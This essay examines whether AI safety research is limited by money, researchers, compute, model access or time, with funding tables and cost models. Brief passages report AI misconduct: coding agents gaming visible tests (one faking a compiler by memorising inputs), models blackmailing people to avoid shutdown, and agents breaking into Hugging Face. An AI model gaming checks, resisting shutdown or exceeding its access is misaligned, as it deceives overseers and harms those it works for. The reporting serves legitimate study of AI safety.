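# Is AI safety research limited by resources, and what would solving it cost?

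## What would it mean for AI safety research to be limited by resources?

Technical AI safety research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended and how to check that they do. It excludes law, policy and public advocacy, which also aim to reduce the risks of AI. Alignment is the part of the field about giving a system the goals and conduct its developers intend. Capabilities research, by contrast, makes AI systems able to do more.

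Governments, foundations and AI companies have to decide how much to spend on safety research without knowing what holds it back. A larger budget should speed up the field if it is short of money and staff, but may help little if progress requires ideas that nobody has had yet. Which of these is the case depends largely on the problem and on what would count as solving it.

### Two problems from the field

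A model can learn to pass its tests without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues at the company Weco AI, 2026) measured this in coding agents, which are AI systems that write and revise software with little human help. The benchmark has 30 programming tasks, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines of code to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. For each task, the agent saw a written specification and a set of tests that each checked a single feature. Hidden tests combined the same features as real use would. For a database, for example, the visible tests checked joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test required both in one query. The researchers measured reward hacking by subtracting the pass rate on the hidden tests from the pass rate on the visible ones.

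Every agent came close to a full score on the visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden test scores was larger for bigger programs. The gap's 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size, and the largest gap on the longest tasks was 100 points. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that only looked up memorised test inputs. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though never zero, and letting the agents search for longer did not reliably close them. Program size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the gap. Because an agent can fail a hidden test through inability as well as gaming, it is safer to read the gap as the amount by which visible tests overstate quality than as a rate of cheating.

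Hidden tests work because the people who write them know what the finished software should do. Examiners lack that knowledge when a system is more capable than they are. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a statement of the AI company's strategy, compares the situation to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's. Researchers call the task of supervising such systems scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions of it. Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016 of making effective use of limited human oversight, and Bowman and colleagues wrote in 2022 of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The difference matters for resources because a developer can hire more reviewers if they are scarce, but hiring does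 not help if no reviewer can follow the work.

Most proposed methods split a hard judgement into smaller ones that a person can make. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that human experts will still disagree on some of the smaller questions. Splitting remains useful as long as each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but it is not known how far that holds for alignment research. Developers can also show reviewers an AI system's own assessment, but *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a recurring problem in which people who see the model's answer may stop judging for themselves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

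### The inputs, and which of them binds

AI safety research requires money, researchers, compute, access to frontier models and calendar time. Money can buy most of the others, but not immediately. Compute, the computing power used to train, run and study AI systems, limits how many experiments researchers can run and how large a model they can use.

Access to frontier models, the most capable in existence, is a separate input because a researcher with a generous grant may still not get it. Anthropic holds that many of the most serious safety problems might arise only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It also says that paying to query a model from outside is not enough for research that examines the model's internal workings or retrains it. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, since it cites the need for frontier research as a major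 reason for its own existence, but the technical point about outside access is hard to dispute. Calendar time matters because some steps must be done in sequence, and safety methods are of little use if they arrive after the systems that need them.

The binding constraint on research is the resource that would speed up progress most at a given moment if there were more of it. A group with twenty researchers, ample funds and no access to the internals of the model it wants to study would gain almost nothing from another researcher. Once the group has access, it may run short of compute, and then of people who can direct the experiments. A claim that the field is short of money or talent therefore applies to a particular time, and often to a particular kind of research.

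Ideas are not on the list because nobody can buy a set number of them. More researchers with more time presumably raise the chance that somebody has the idea a problem needs, but nobody can say by how much, and much of the disagreement about resources is about the size of that effect.

### Would more help, would enough suffice, and is there a solution?

People arguing about funding often conflate three claims: that more resources would help now, that enough resources would solve the problem, and that the problem can be solved at all.

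Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, thinks more effort would reduce the risk from AI. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, an article from early 2026, quotes him as writing that risk seems "very elastic to how much people try". He also wrote that political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety could bring the existential risk from misaligned AI down to 7 percent, which is still far more risk than engineers would accept in a bridge.

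More resources can help even if no amount would produce a safe superintelligence. Anthropic describes a pessimistic scenario in which people cannot control, or dictate values to, a system broadly more intelligent than themselves. Safety research would still be worth funding in that scenario, because its repeated failures would be evidence that the problem has no solution, and better ways of measuring danger would help persuade governments to stop the development of such systems. An extra million dollars might let researchers give that warning some months earlier.

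The problem may also be solvable, but not by spending alone. One of the field's most pessimistic essays, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls the basic challenge too difficult but says that none of this is about anything "impossible in principle". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Transformer also cites, thinks that safe AI is possible but that companies will not build it without regulation, because they would have to make their systems millions of times safer to match the risk levels that society accepts from nuclear reactors. Arguments that the problem has no solution are a separate matter.

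### Total cost, marginal return and willingness to pay

Total cost means all the resources used from the start of the field until AI systems meet a stated standard of safety. Marginal return is the progress that the next unit of money or labour would produce. Willingness to pay is the most that a person, company or government would give up to have the problem solved, which depends on what they think is at stake. A problem can have both an enormous total cost and a high marginal return. For example, a railway can be enormously expensive to build, while the next mile of track brings a large benefit if it reaches a town.

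Marginal returns also differ sharply within the field. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, describes a case at each extreme in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). In test scenarios, models released in early 2025 would blackmail people to prevent their own shutdown. His colleagues wrote additional training data targeting this family of faults, and the rate in their tests fell to practically zero from the autumn 2025 models onward. For much of the same year, his scalable oversight researchers worked on hard "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear-cut way to judge an answer. They made little progress, and Leike writes that they do not really know why.

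### Choosing a finish line

Estimating the total cost of solving AI safety requires saying what would count as solving it. *‘AI Alignment’ Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, a position paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, distinguishes three concepts of alignment and argues that a measure can advance one while setting back another. Even people who agree on the concept may be thinking of systems with very different abilities.

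The nearest goal is good behaviour from today's models. Leike reports rapid progress towards it in 2025, measured by automated audits in which one model tries to lure another into misconduct and a third grades the result. He calls this measure very imperfect, but the best available. He also describes the present work as alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. Hubinger, from another team at Anthropic, made the same point in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). Reviewers sometimes needed AI help with records of a model's work because the records were long, but the work itself was still within human understanding.

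A more distant line is a trustworthy human-level system, in particular one that can do alignment research. OpenAI adopted this as a stepping stone in 2023. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, describes the plan for a new team to build a human-level alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem, all within four years. Leike, who led that team with Ilya Sutskever before moving to Anthropic, still defends the idea. He argues that people only have to build a system that is as good as they are at alignment research and more trustworthy, rather than align superintelligence themselves, and that they can check its work because it is in their own field. Anyone who accepts this argument will stop counting human effort much earlier than someone who does not.

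The most distant goal concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than any human expert at nearly every cognitive task. Joe Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025) counts the problem as solved when people have built superintelligent agents, can safely use their main beneficial abilities, and have avoided a loss of control in which AI systems acting against their designers' intentions become the dominant actors on the planet. Carlsmith deliberately does not require that the methods stay safe up to the most powerful AI anyone could ever build, that they let a careful developer keep pace with a reckless one, or that safety last for ever. He also notes that people can avoid the problem by not building such agents. Research would then need little money, and the main loss would be any benefits people could not get by other means.

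### The cost of finding a method and the cost of using it

Even after someone finds an alignment method, developers have to apply it to each new model. This extra burden is usually called the alignment tax. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post Leike wrote while at OpenAI, divides it into lost performance, development effort and delay before release. He proposes measuring lost performance by the extra computation needed to recover it. For example, if a developer must run the aligned model twice and keep the better answer, the tax is 100 percent. Development effort covers researchers' time, compute and payments to people who rate the model's answers. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, he roughly guessed that this effort was 5 to 20 percent of what it had cost to develop GPT-3, the model it was built on. As for delay, the sequence of training steps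 took about nine months for GPT-3 and later about three, because the team could reuse data and code.

These figures are old, and the first is a guess by someone close to the work. The distinction he draws next has aged better. Suppose that each generation of models needs a fixed amount of alignment work, done by AI systems, at a basic cost of 1 percent of developing the new model. If those AI systems carry a tax of 1,000 percent, the work costs eleven times as much, but that is only 11 percent of the model's development cost. Suppose instead that a single discovery would align systems of any ability. The project is then affordable if the discovery's total cost, X, is less than Y, the sum that humanity could raise before it is too late. Unless X and Y are close, even a tenfold tax may not change the outcome. Willingness to pay matters because it limits Y.

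A simplified sum, offered only as an illustration, combines the two cases. Let F be the one-off cost of finding a method, D the cost of developing each generation of models, and t the fraction of D that alignment adds. After n generations the total is

F + n × t × D.

If t falls almost to zero, the total settles near F. Otherwise the total grows with every generation, and a single figure requires an end date as well as a standard of safety. In practice t is unlikely to stay constant. Leike expects existing techniques to fail at some point as models become more capable, and each failure would add the cost of finding a new method.

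### Olah's difficulty scale

In 2023 Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a diagram that researchers still use to describe where they disagree. Its horizontal axis shows how hard AI safety might be, and is marked trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. Apollo is the American Moon programme. P versus NP is the open question in computer science of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The diagram shows a person's view as a probability distribution, a curve that is higher over the difficulties they find more likely.

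One way to read the diagram is that each advance in safety covers somewhat harder cases than the last, and so raises the probability that the available methods are enough. For example, someone might assign, with invented numbers, a probability of 10 percent to trivial, 25 to steam engine, 35 to Apollo, 20 to P versus NP and 10 to impossible. For this person, methods that can handle a steam-engine problem give a 35 percent chance of safety. Methods that can handle an Apollo problem raise it to 70 percent, but no budget can raise it above 90 percent, because of the 10 percent chance that the problem is impossible.

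Olah took the underlying idea from three scenarios in a 2023 statement by Anthropic, which treated the difficulty of AI safety as unknown. In the optimistic scenario, techniques that already existed in 2023 are largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. Anthropic expected its own research to matter most in this scenario. In the pessimistic scenario, the problem is essentially unsolvable. Anthropic warned that the worst cases might look like the optimistic scenario until very powerful systems exist, so good results on present models do not show which scenario is true.

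Hubinger places the problem between trivial and steam engine on this scale if all that remains is to train away faults that people can easily detect, and he expects the field to cope in that case. He thinks an Apollo-sized problem is still very possible, because there is little evidence so far about systems that people cannot check. He is somewhat sceptical that the problem is as hard as P versus NP.

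Readers disagree about what the axis measures. On one reading it measures total effort and could be relabelled in hours of work. Dearnaley (2026), in *How hard a problem is alignment*, argues that this cannot be right for the upper half, because he estimates that P versus NP has taken far less labour than Apollo did. He concludes that beyond Apollo the scale measures how far a problem needs a change of paradigm, which governments cannot obtain by adding money and people. The post *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* raises a different doubt, about the lower half. It gives the example of Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, who in 1769 built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes, which no earlier steam device had needed, and allegedly drove it into a wall. He survived to learn from the mistake, but the developers of a superintelligent system might not. One commenter replied that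 a fair reading of the diagram already counts such dangers as part of the difficulty. Another took "steam engine" to mean that present methods of training and testing, or others about as hard to develop, will keep working up to superintelligence.

How we read the axis affects what we can infer about cost. If it measures effort, each mark short of "impossible" corresponds to some budget, however large. If Dearnaley is right, that holds only as far as Apollo, and someone who places AI safety at the P versus NP mark cannot say what solving it would cost.

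## What resources does the field have, and which runs out first?

### Researchers

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), McAleese estimated that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from about 300 in his 2022 estimate, and that another 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. He listed 67 active technical organisations and guessed the size of each from its staff page, LinkedIn profiles and published work. The largest was the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, with an estimated 50 people. He estimated 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI, and 31 at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do.

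McAleese counted teams that work full time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. The count leaves out staff who do safety work only some of the time, and he acknowledged that the large companies could have many of them. It probably includes some people who do little research themselves, since it covers organisations such as MATS, which trains new researchers.

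Some readers thought McAleese's figures for the companies were too low. One believed that Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. Another noticed that the 2025 post gave higher numbers for past years than the 2022 post had, and suggested that McAleese keeps finding people he had missed. If so, the true total might be 50 to 100 percent above his estimate, or roughly 900 to 1,200 people in 2025. McAleese replied that part of the revision came from a change of method, which weakens the argument, though he had also added organisations to the list.

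The field seems to be growing by 20 to 25 percent a year. McAleese fitted a curve to his data and got 21 percent for staff, while growth from 300 people in 2022 to 600 in 2025 works out at 26 percent a year. Both figures are rough. The two counts cover different sets of organisations, and the curve assumes that every organisation had its present staff from the day it opened, so Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers appear in the data from 2010. That assumption makes the early field look too large and its growth too slow. Extrapolating from the 2025 count at these rates gives about 730 to 760 people in 2026. One reader reckoned that capabilities research was growing by 30 to 40 percent a year. If so, safety researchers are a shrinking share of the people working on advanced AI.

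### Money

Outside the AI companies, most of the money comes from a few philanthropic funders. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest. It mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The estimates below date from August 2026, use public information, and cover AI safety broadly, including policy.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
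|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1,000M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250M |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $20M |

The columns add up to $535 million and $1.77 billion, but neither sum is a reliable total for technical research. Funders give to one another, so some dollars may be counted twice, and much of the money goes to other work. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team made about $140 million of grants in 2025, roughly a third of the $400 million in the table. The OpenAI Foundation's programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as model safety. If a third of the $535 million in the 2025 column was technical, philanthropists spent about $180 million on technical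 research that year.

The 2026 column is even less reliable. Longview's figure assumes that the second half of the year will match the first. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is hard to reconcile with what its chief executive, Alexander Berger, has said. According to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, he expects the organization to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all causes, about half of it to global health charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. Spending the other billion on AI safety would leave little or nothing for animal welfare and other causes.

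Governments contribute smaller sums. In February 2026 the British government announced £27 million for the Alignment Project, a research fund that the UK AI Security Institute runs. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of that. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists 60 projects in eight countries among the first grants.

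None of these figures include what the AI companies spend on their own safety teams, but headcount gives a rough idea. McAleese's list has 90 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. If each cost $1 million to $3 million a year in pay and compute, a range chosen purely for illustration, the four companies would spend $90 million to $270 million a year. That is about as much as philanthropists spent on technical research in 2025, and the companies' total would double if McAleese missed half the staff. It is also unclear what to count as safety spending. When Leike's colleagues at Anthropic wrote training data to stop their models from blackmailing people, they were both doing safety research and improving a product.

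Funders also give away much less each year than they have. Forbes India's *Change agents*, a late 2025 profile of Moskovitz and Tuna, put their remaining money at about $21 billion, split between his personal fortune and their foundation. They gave more than $600 million to all causes in the 2025 fiscal year, and at that pace the money would last about 35 years. The couple want to give most of it away as fast as they can, but it keeps growing. A project can therefore go without a grant even when its most likely funder still has billions of dollars.

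### Compute and access to models

Outside researchers usually get modest amounts of compute. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* offers each fellow a stipend and at least £2,500 of compute. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits on the company's platform for research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The Alignment Project typically gives each project £50,000 to £1 million and may add computing resources, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

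These examples suggest which kinds of work are feasible outside the companies, though they are not a survey of the field. Theorists need hardly any compute, and the Alignment Project also supports work in game theory, cryptography and computational complexity. A few thousand pounds is enough for many experiments on small models, but not for retraining a model as large as those the leading companies sell. When OpenAI gave money to the Alignment Project, it said that companies like itself are uniquely placed to do research that depends on large-scale computing and advanced models, and that independent teams are needed for ideas that do not fit any one company's plans.

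Researchers also need access, and only the owner of a closed model can let them study it from the inside. During a test in July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then brought in two outside groups, Redwood Research and METR, to investigate. The Next Web reports that Greenblatt of Redwood and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Redwood already had a grant of about $36.6 million from Coefficient Giving, but it could study the incident up close only because OpenAI invited it in.

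### How the shortage has moved

In 2021, people generally thought the field had enough money. They often heard that donors close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct giving to where it does the most good, had pledged billions of dollars that nobody yet knew how to spend. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) recalls struggling to find applicants worth supporting when he helped choose grants in 2021 for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn.

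The cryptocurrency exchange FTX then seemed about to add to the surplus. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, financed a charity called the Future Fund, and people left their jobs to start AI safety organisations, expecting grants. FTX collapsed in late 2022. Some groups never received the money they had counted on, and others faced demands to return money they had already received. Funding fell back to roughly its earlier level, but more people were competing for it, so funders could turn down projects they would have supported a year before. When Mowshowitz returned to the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2024, he found plenty of good applicants, and in 2025 many of them were growing beyond what the fund could support.

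Favaloro, who worked on technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, wrote that his team had too few people to assess proposals and had trouble hiring more. He added that when the team looked for opportunities it had missed, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. Both can be true, because a good researcher with no organisation, budget or written plan will not appear in a search for proposals, and somebody has to spend months helping to turn their idea into a proposal.

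Prospective funding grew again in 2026. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) values that pledge at $112 billion at the offering price. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* had valued it at $37.8 billion eight months earlier, so the pledge's value has roughly tripled with the share price.

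Anthropic is also setting aside 5 percent of its shares for a public benefit fund and will match some employees' gifts. Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) repeats an estimate that the fund, staff pledges and company matches could total $156 billion. This estimate seems to exclude the founders' $112 billion, though this is unclear. The fund would be worth $75 billion at a $1.5 trillion valuation, so the fund and the founders' money alone would come to $187 billion.

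Little of this is available yet, and much of it may never go to AI safety. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders' pledges are not legally binding. AsiaOne reports that charities working on global health and animal welfare hope to receive some of the money, and Transformer expects political campaigns to benefit too. Some of the organisations best placed to use the money will also refuse it. METR, for example, told Transformer that it takes no donations from AI companies or their executives because it evaluates their models. Donors whose wealth depends on the AI industry may also be less interested in researchers who want to criticise it.

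Funding could also shrink if AI shares fall. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80 percent of their value within two years. One commenter on a draft relayed an AI system's estimate of 10 percent and said his own guess would have been higher, if anything. Chen suspects that older donors such as Tallinn and Moskovitz also have much of their wealth in AI, so safety research could lose its old and new funders together. Another commenter wondered whether this would matter much, because a crash might also slow AI progress and make the need for money less urgent. That seems only partly reassuring, because organisations that had hired in expectation of donations would still have to dismiss people, as they did after FTX collapsed, and rebuilding a research team takes longer than losing one.

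### How much could the field absorb?

Absorptive capacity is the amount a field can spend in a year without a sharp fall in the value of what it buys. In *AI safety philanthropic capital*, Chuzeville (2026) uses a scenario built in July 2026 to compare this amount with the money that may be coming. He starts from the wealth tied up in OpenAI and Anthropic and estimates how much of it donors can turn into cash, how much they will pay out each year, and what share will go to AI safety, which he defines strictly. This gives a yearly funding target, and he asks how much of it the field could use well with the talent it has.

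In his central case, funding rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028 and then stays almost flat until 2035. The 2028 figure is 31 times his estimate of $0.22 billion for 2025, but the field can use only $0.92 billion well in 2028, or 4.2 times the 2025 level. Donors would have to hold back the rest, release it in stages or spend it on building up the field. Between 2028 and 2032 this excess would total about $20 billion. The amount the field can use catches up with funding in 2033, and by 2035 it reaches $14.86 billion a year, more than twice what donors offer.

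The result depends on several assumptions:

- Only two sources count towards the central figure, the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI ($221.5 billion) and the wealth of Anthropic's founders ($78.3 billion).
- Both sources become much easier to turn into cash in 2028.
- The companies keep roughly the value that private investors gave them.
- Donors pay out steadily and keep giving a stable share to AI safety.
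- The field learns to use much more money each year.

Chuzeville calls his work a scenario, not a forecast, and invites people to change the inputs. Small changes have large effects. If the founders own one percentage point more or less of Anthropic, yearly funding changes by $326 million, more than his figure for the whole field in 2025. Anthropic has since listed earlier than he assumed, so the money may start to arrive before 2028.

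His assumption about the field's growth matters even more, and it looks optimistic. To go from $0.92 billion in 2028 to $14.86 billion in 2035, absorptive capacity must grow by about 49 percent a year, more than twice the growth rate McAleese found for the number of researchers. If it grew by 21 percent a year instead, it would reach only about $3.5 billion in 2035, and donors would still be offering almost twice as much as the field could use. These calculations are rough, and capacity could grow faster than headcount if each researcher used far more compute or directed AI systems that did part of the work. Still, donors can sell shares within a year once the rules allow it, whereas an organisation needs several years to train people who can run a research programme, so the scenario's mismatch between funding and capacity is more plausible than any of its dollar figures.

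### What would happen if each input doubled?

A simple way to look for the resource that most limits research is to imagine doubling one resource, with the others unchanged, and estimate how much more good research would follow within a year or two.

Doubling the field's funding would help some groups immediately. A commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* named five organisations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. He called this a quick list to prove a point, and Tarbell supports journalism rather than research. The total of $50 million is less than a tenth of what the main funders gave in 2025. Most of the extra money would have to go to organisations that do not exist yet or to projects that nobody has assessed.

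ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* argues that independent safety work in China is held back mainly by lack of funds. Its author met capable people in Beijing who wanted to work on AI safety full time, but the only openings were poorly funded doctoral places and a handful of jobs. Chinese charities must work under the Communist Party's leadership, which makes it hard to fund independent organisations even though the country has hundreds of billionaires. A few million dollars that could legally reach would-be safety researchers in China might pay for more new research than the same sum would in San Francisco.

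The evidence that the field needs more grantmakers is stronger. A rough estimate from inside the profession is that in early 2026 perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world were assessing and recommending AI safety grants as their main work. Coefficient Giving's technical team roughly tripled its staff during 2025, and its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to $140 million in 2025. The team judged that the benefit per dollar stayed about the same. If that is right, good projects had been going without money because nobody had time to look at them. However, the team was evaluating its own grants, and it will take years to see what the research was worth.

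The amount of money per grantmaker could soon become extreme. If 30 to 60 people handled the $1.77 billion expected for 2026, each would be responsible for $30 million to $60 million. At Chuzeville's target for 2028, each would be responsible for $114 million to $228 million. A larger staff could read applications faster and also find more founders, suggest more projects and help more applicants plan, which take up much of a grantmaker's time. *Project Tailwind*, Coefficient Giving's call for founders, refers to "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns", which suggests that the organization lacks people to start projects as well as people to assess them.

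Prizes could relieve the shortage of grantmakers, most easily for problems that are already well defined. A funder names a result and pays whoever achieves it, which doesn't require many grantmakers. The $10 million Ansari X Prize, for a privately built spacecraft that could fly twice in two weeks, drew 26 teams that together spent more than $100 million. A prize for coding agents that do as well on hidden tests as on visible ones could work the same way, because anyone can check the score. The rules for a prize in scalable oversight would be much harder to write, because the difficulty in that field is that people cannot tell whether the answer is right.

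Training programmes have plenty of applicants and could quickly double their intake if they had twice as many mentors. MATS takes about 100 people at a time and admits 4 to 7 percent of applicants, which implies about 1,400 to 2,500 applications for each group. Many of those applicants may be unsuited to the work, but the number applying for one intake is still two to four times McAleese's count of technical researchers. A nine-week place on the Pivotal fellowship costs little, with a stipend of £6,000 to £8,000, £2,000 for travel and accommodation, and compute. The scarce resource is the attention of mentors from Google DeepMind, Redwood Research and similar places, who give up research time to teach.

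More compute and better access would help a narrower group of researchers a lot. Someone who studies the internals of frontier models may be unable to start without both, while a theorist would gain little from either. Researchers outside the companies probably run short of access before compute, since another $50,000 in credits would not give them access to a closed model's internals. Those inside probably run short of compute first, because they already have the models but must share the machines with colleagues building the next product.

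Doubling the number of experienced researchers would probably help the field more than doubling any other resource. They choose problems, supervise beginners, judge proposals and found organisations, so their scarcity causes much of the shortage of mentors, grantmakers and founders. Funders easily attract bright graduates but struggle to recruit people with six or more years of work experience who know AI safety and can manage a team. Moving one of these people into grantmaking or mentoring also worsens the shortage of researchers. Attendees at a 2026 summit of safety leaders broadly agreed that talent is the binding constraint, although many of them recruit for a living and would feel that shortage first.

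Even an ample supply of experienced people does not guarantee progress. Leike's scalable oversight researchers made little headway on fuzzy tasks in 2025, although they had better pay, stronger colleagues, more compute and better access to frontier models than most of the field. Nobody knows whether a second team of the same quality would solve that kind of problem sooner or get stuck in the same place.

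## Can more people and money make up for a lack of time?

Safety researchers have to finish their methods before companies build the systems those methods are meant for, and they neither know nor control when that will happen. A rich enough funder could quickly hire ten times as many people, but whether those people could do twenty years of work in two depends on how much of it can be done in parallel.

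### Two simple models

Suppose that a task would take the present field 20 years. Economists who study growth often assume that research speed rises with headcount raised to some power, λ. With k times as many people, the task then takes

20 / k^λ years,

and the total labour bill is k^(1−λ) times the original. If λ is 1, twice as many people work twice as fast and cost no more in the end. If λ is 0.5, ten times as many people work only 3.2 times as fast, so they finish in 6.3 years and cost 3.2 times as much. Economists call the loss "stepping on toes", because some researchers repeat what others are already doing.

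A different model, which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law, sets aside part of the task as serial work, whose steps must follow one another. If 30 percent of the 20-year task is serial, that part takes six years however many people there are, and the rest divides perfectly. The task then takes

6 + 14 / k years.

Ten times as many people finish in 7.4 years, and no number of people can finish in under six.

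| People | Years if λ = 0.5 | Labour cost | Years if 30% is serial | Labour cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present field | 20 | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| 2 times | 14.1 | 1.4 | 13 | 1.3 |
| 10 times | 6.3 | 3.2 | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 10 | 6.1 | 31 |

These calculations are illustrative, and the last column assumes the project pays everyone from start to finish. If it hired the extra people only when they had work to do, labour would cost no more than before.

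The two models give nearly the same result for a tenfold expansion but very different results for a hundredfold one. A funder who watched the field grow from 600 people to 6,000 would therefore learn little about which model to trust for growth from 6,000 to 60,000.

In practice both limits probably apply. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), an economist at the research institute Epoch AI, gives the example of engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could double it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Trammell argues that the useful amount of research is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of dividing and recombining their work. Better tools can raise the second limit. For example,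 an accurate simulator of the production line would let the engineers run many tests at once.

### What economists have measured

*Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) pooled published estimates of λ and found an average of about 0.2. At that value, ten times as many people would make progress only 1.6 times as fast. The 20-year task would take 12.6 years and cost 6.3 times as much. Halving the time would require 32 times as many people.

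Estimates vary widely around the average. They tend to be higher when economists measure research by the labour that goes into it, and lower when they look only at rich countries. Sequeira and Neves also found some evidence of publication bias, so the published studies may not be a fair sample of the results economists obtained. Still, *An empirical contribution to knowledge production and economic growth*, an OECD paper on 19 countries, also reports "ample evidence of duplicate R&D".

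The best-known study in this area, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), compares the number of researchers needed for the same proportional advance at different dates. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This shows that later advances take more work than earlier ones. People sometimes cite it as proof that adding researchers achieves little, but it doesn't measure λ, which concerns the effect of a larger team at one moment. Advances in a field could get much harder over time even if adding researchers at any one moment brought almost proportional gains.

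Whether research is getting harder depends on how progress is measured. Constant exponential growth may not be the right benchmark, according to a commentary in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*. Each doubling of chip density adds twice as many transistors as the one before, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to take the same effort. AI safety has no agreed measure of progress to which such a benchmark could apply.

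These numbers don't carry over directly to AI safety. They describe whole economies or mature industries, where thousands of laboratories pursue similar products, while the safety field has about 600 technical researchers and many problems that hardly anyone works on. Duplication should be less of a problem there, so λ is probably well above 0.2 for the next few hundred people. Coefficient Giving judged that its benefit per dollar held steady while its technical grants more than tripled, which fits this view, though it was judging its own work. Returns would presumably fall as the field grew and newcomers crowded into the same few topics. Trammell writes that economists have barely studied how far research can be divided, and suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time to see when extra agents stop helping.

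### Soares's argument that the deepest work is serial

Nate Soares (2022), who leads MIRI, argues in *A note about differential technological development* that alignment research lacks time more than anything else. He asks readers to suppose that aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking, would take 1,000 person-years. A person-year is one person's full-time work for a year.

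In his example, 900 of the person-years divide into five-year pieces, so 180 people could complete them in five years. He thinks it would more realistically take 1,800 people ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The other 100 person-years consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, and nobody can finish any of them sooner. If AGI is 26 years away, research that brings it forward by two years is then fatal, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of the divisible work.

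The critical part of this example needs only four people at a time, and any large foundation could easily pay for them. Total effort is therefore a poor guide to how long a problem will take.

Soares was answering people who said their research advanced capabilities but advanced alignment more. He thinks most of them were using up scarce time to speed up work that a larger field could do later anyway. He invented his numbers, and he says his real picture is more complicated. His argument depends on his view that the field lacks a theoretical understanding of minds and the right concepts for thinking about them.

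Work of that kind has often been slow. Soares doubts that anyone could have developed Einstein's general relativity, or rebuilt algebraic geometry as Alexander Grothendieck did, without spending years rethinking the basic ideas. He also thinks that technical fields tend to grow up around slightly bad concepts. A new generation learns enough from these concepts to understand the problem, and is young enough to find another way of looking at it. If alignment needs three rounds of this, a huge field working for five years will not be enough, and even 25 years seems fast to him.

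By contrast, he expects the study of how AI systems behave to be easy to split among many researchers, because they can all observe the same system at once. He imagines a very large number of them studying the first artificial mind, if they have good enough tools for looking inside it.

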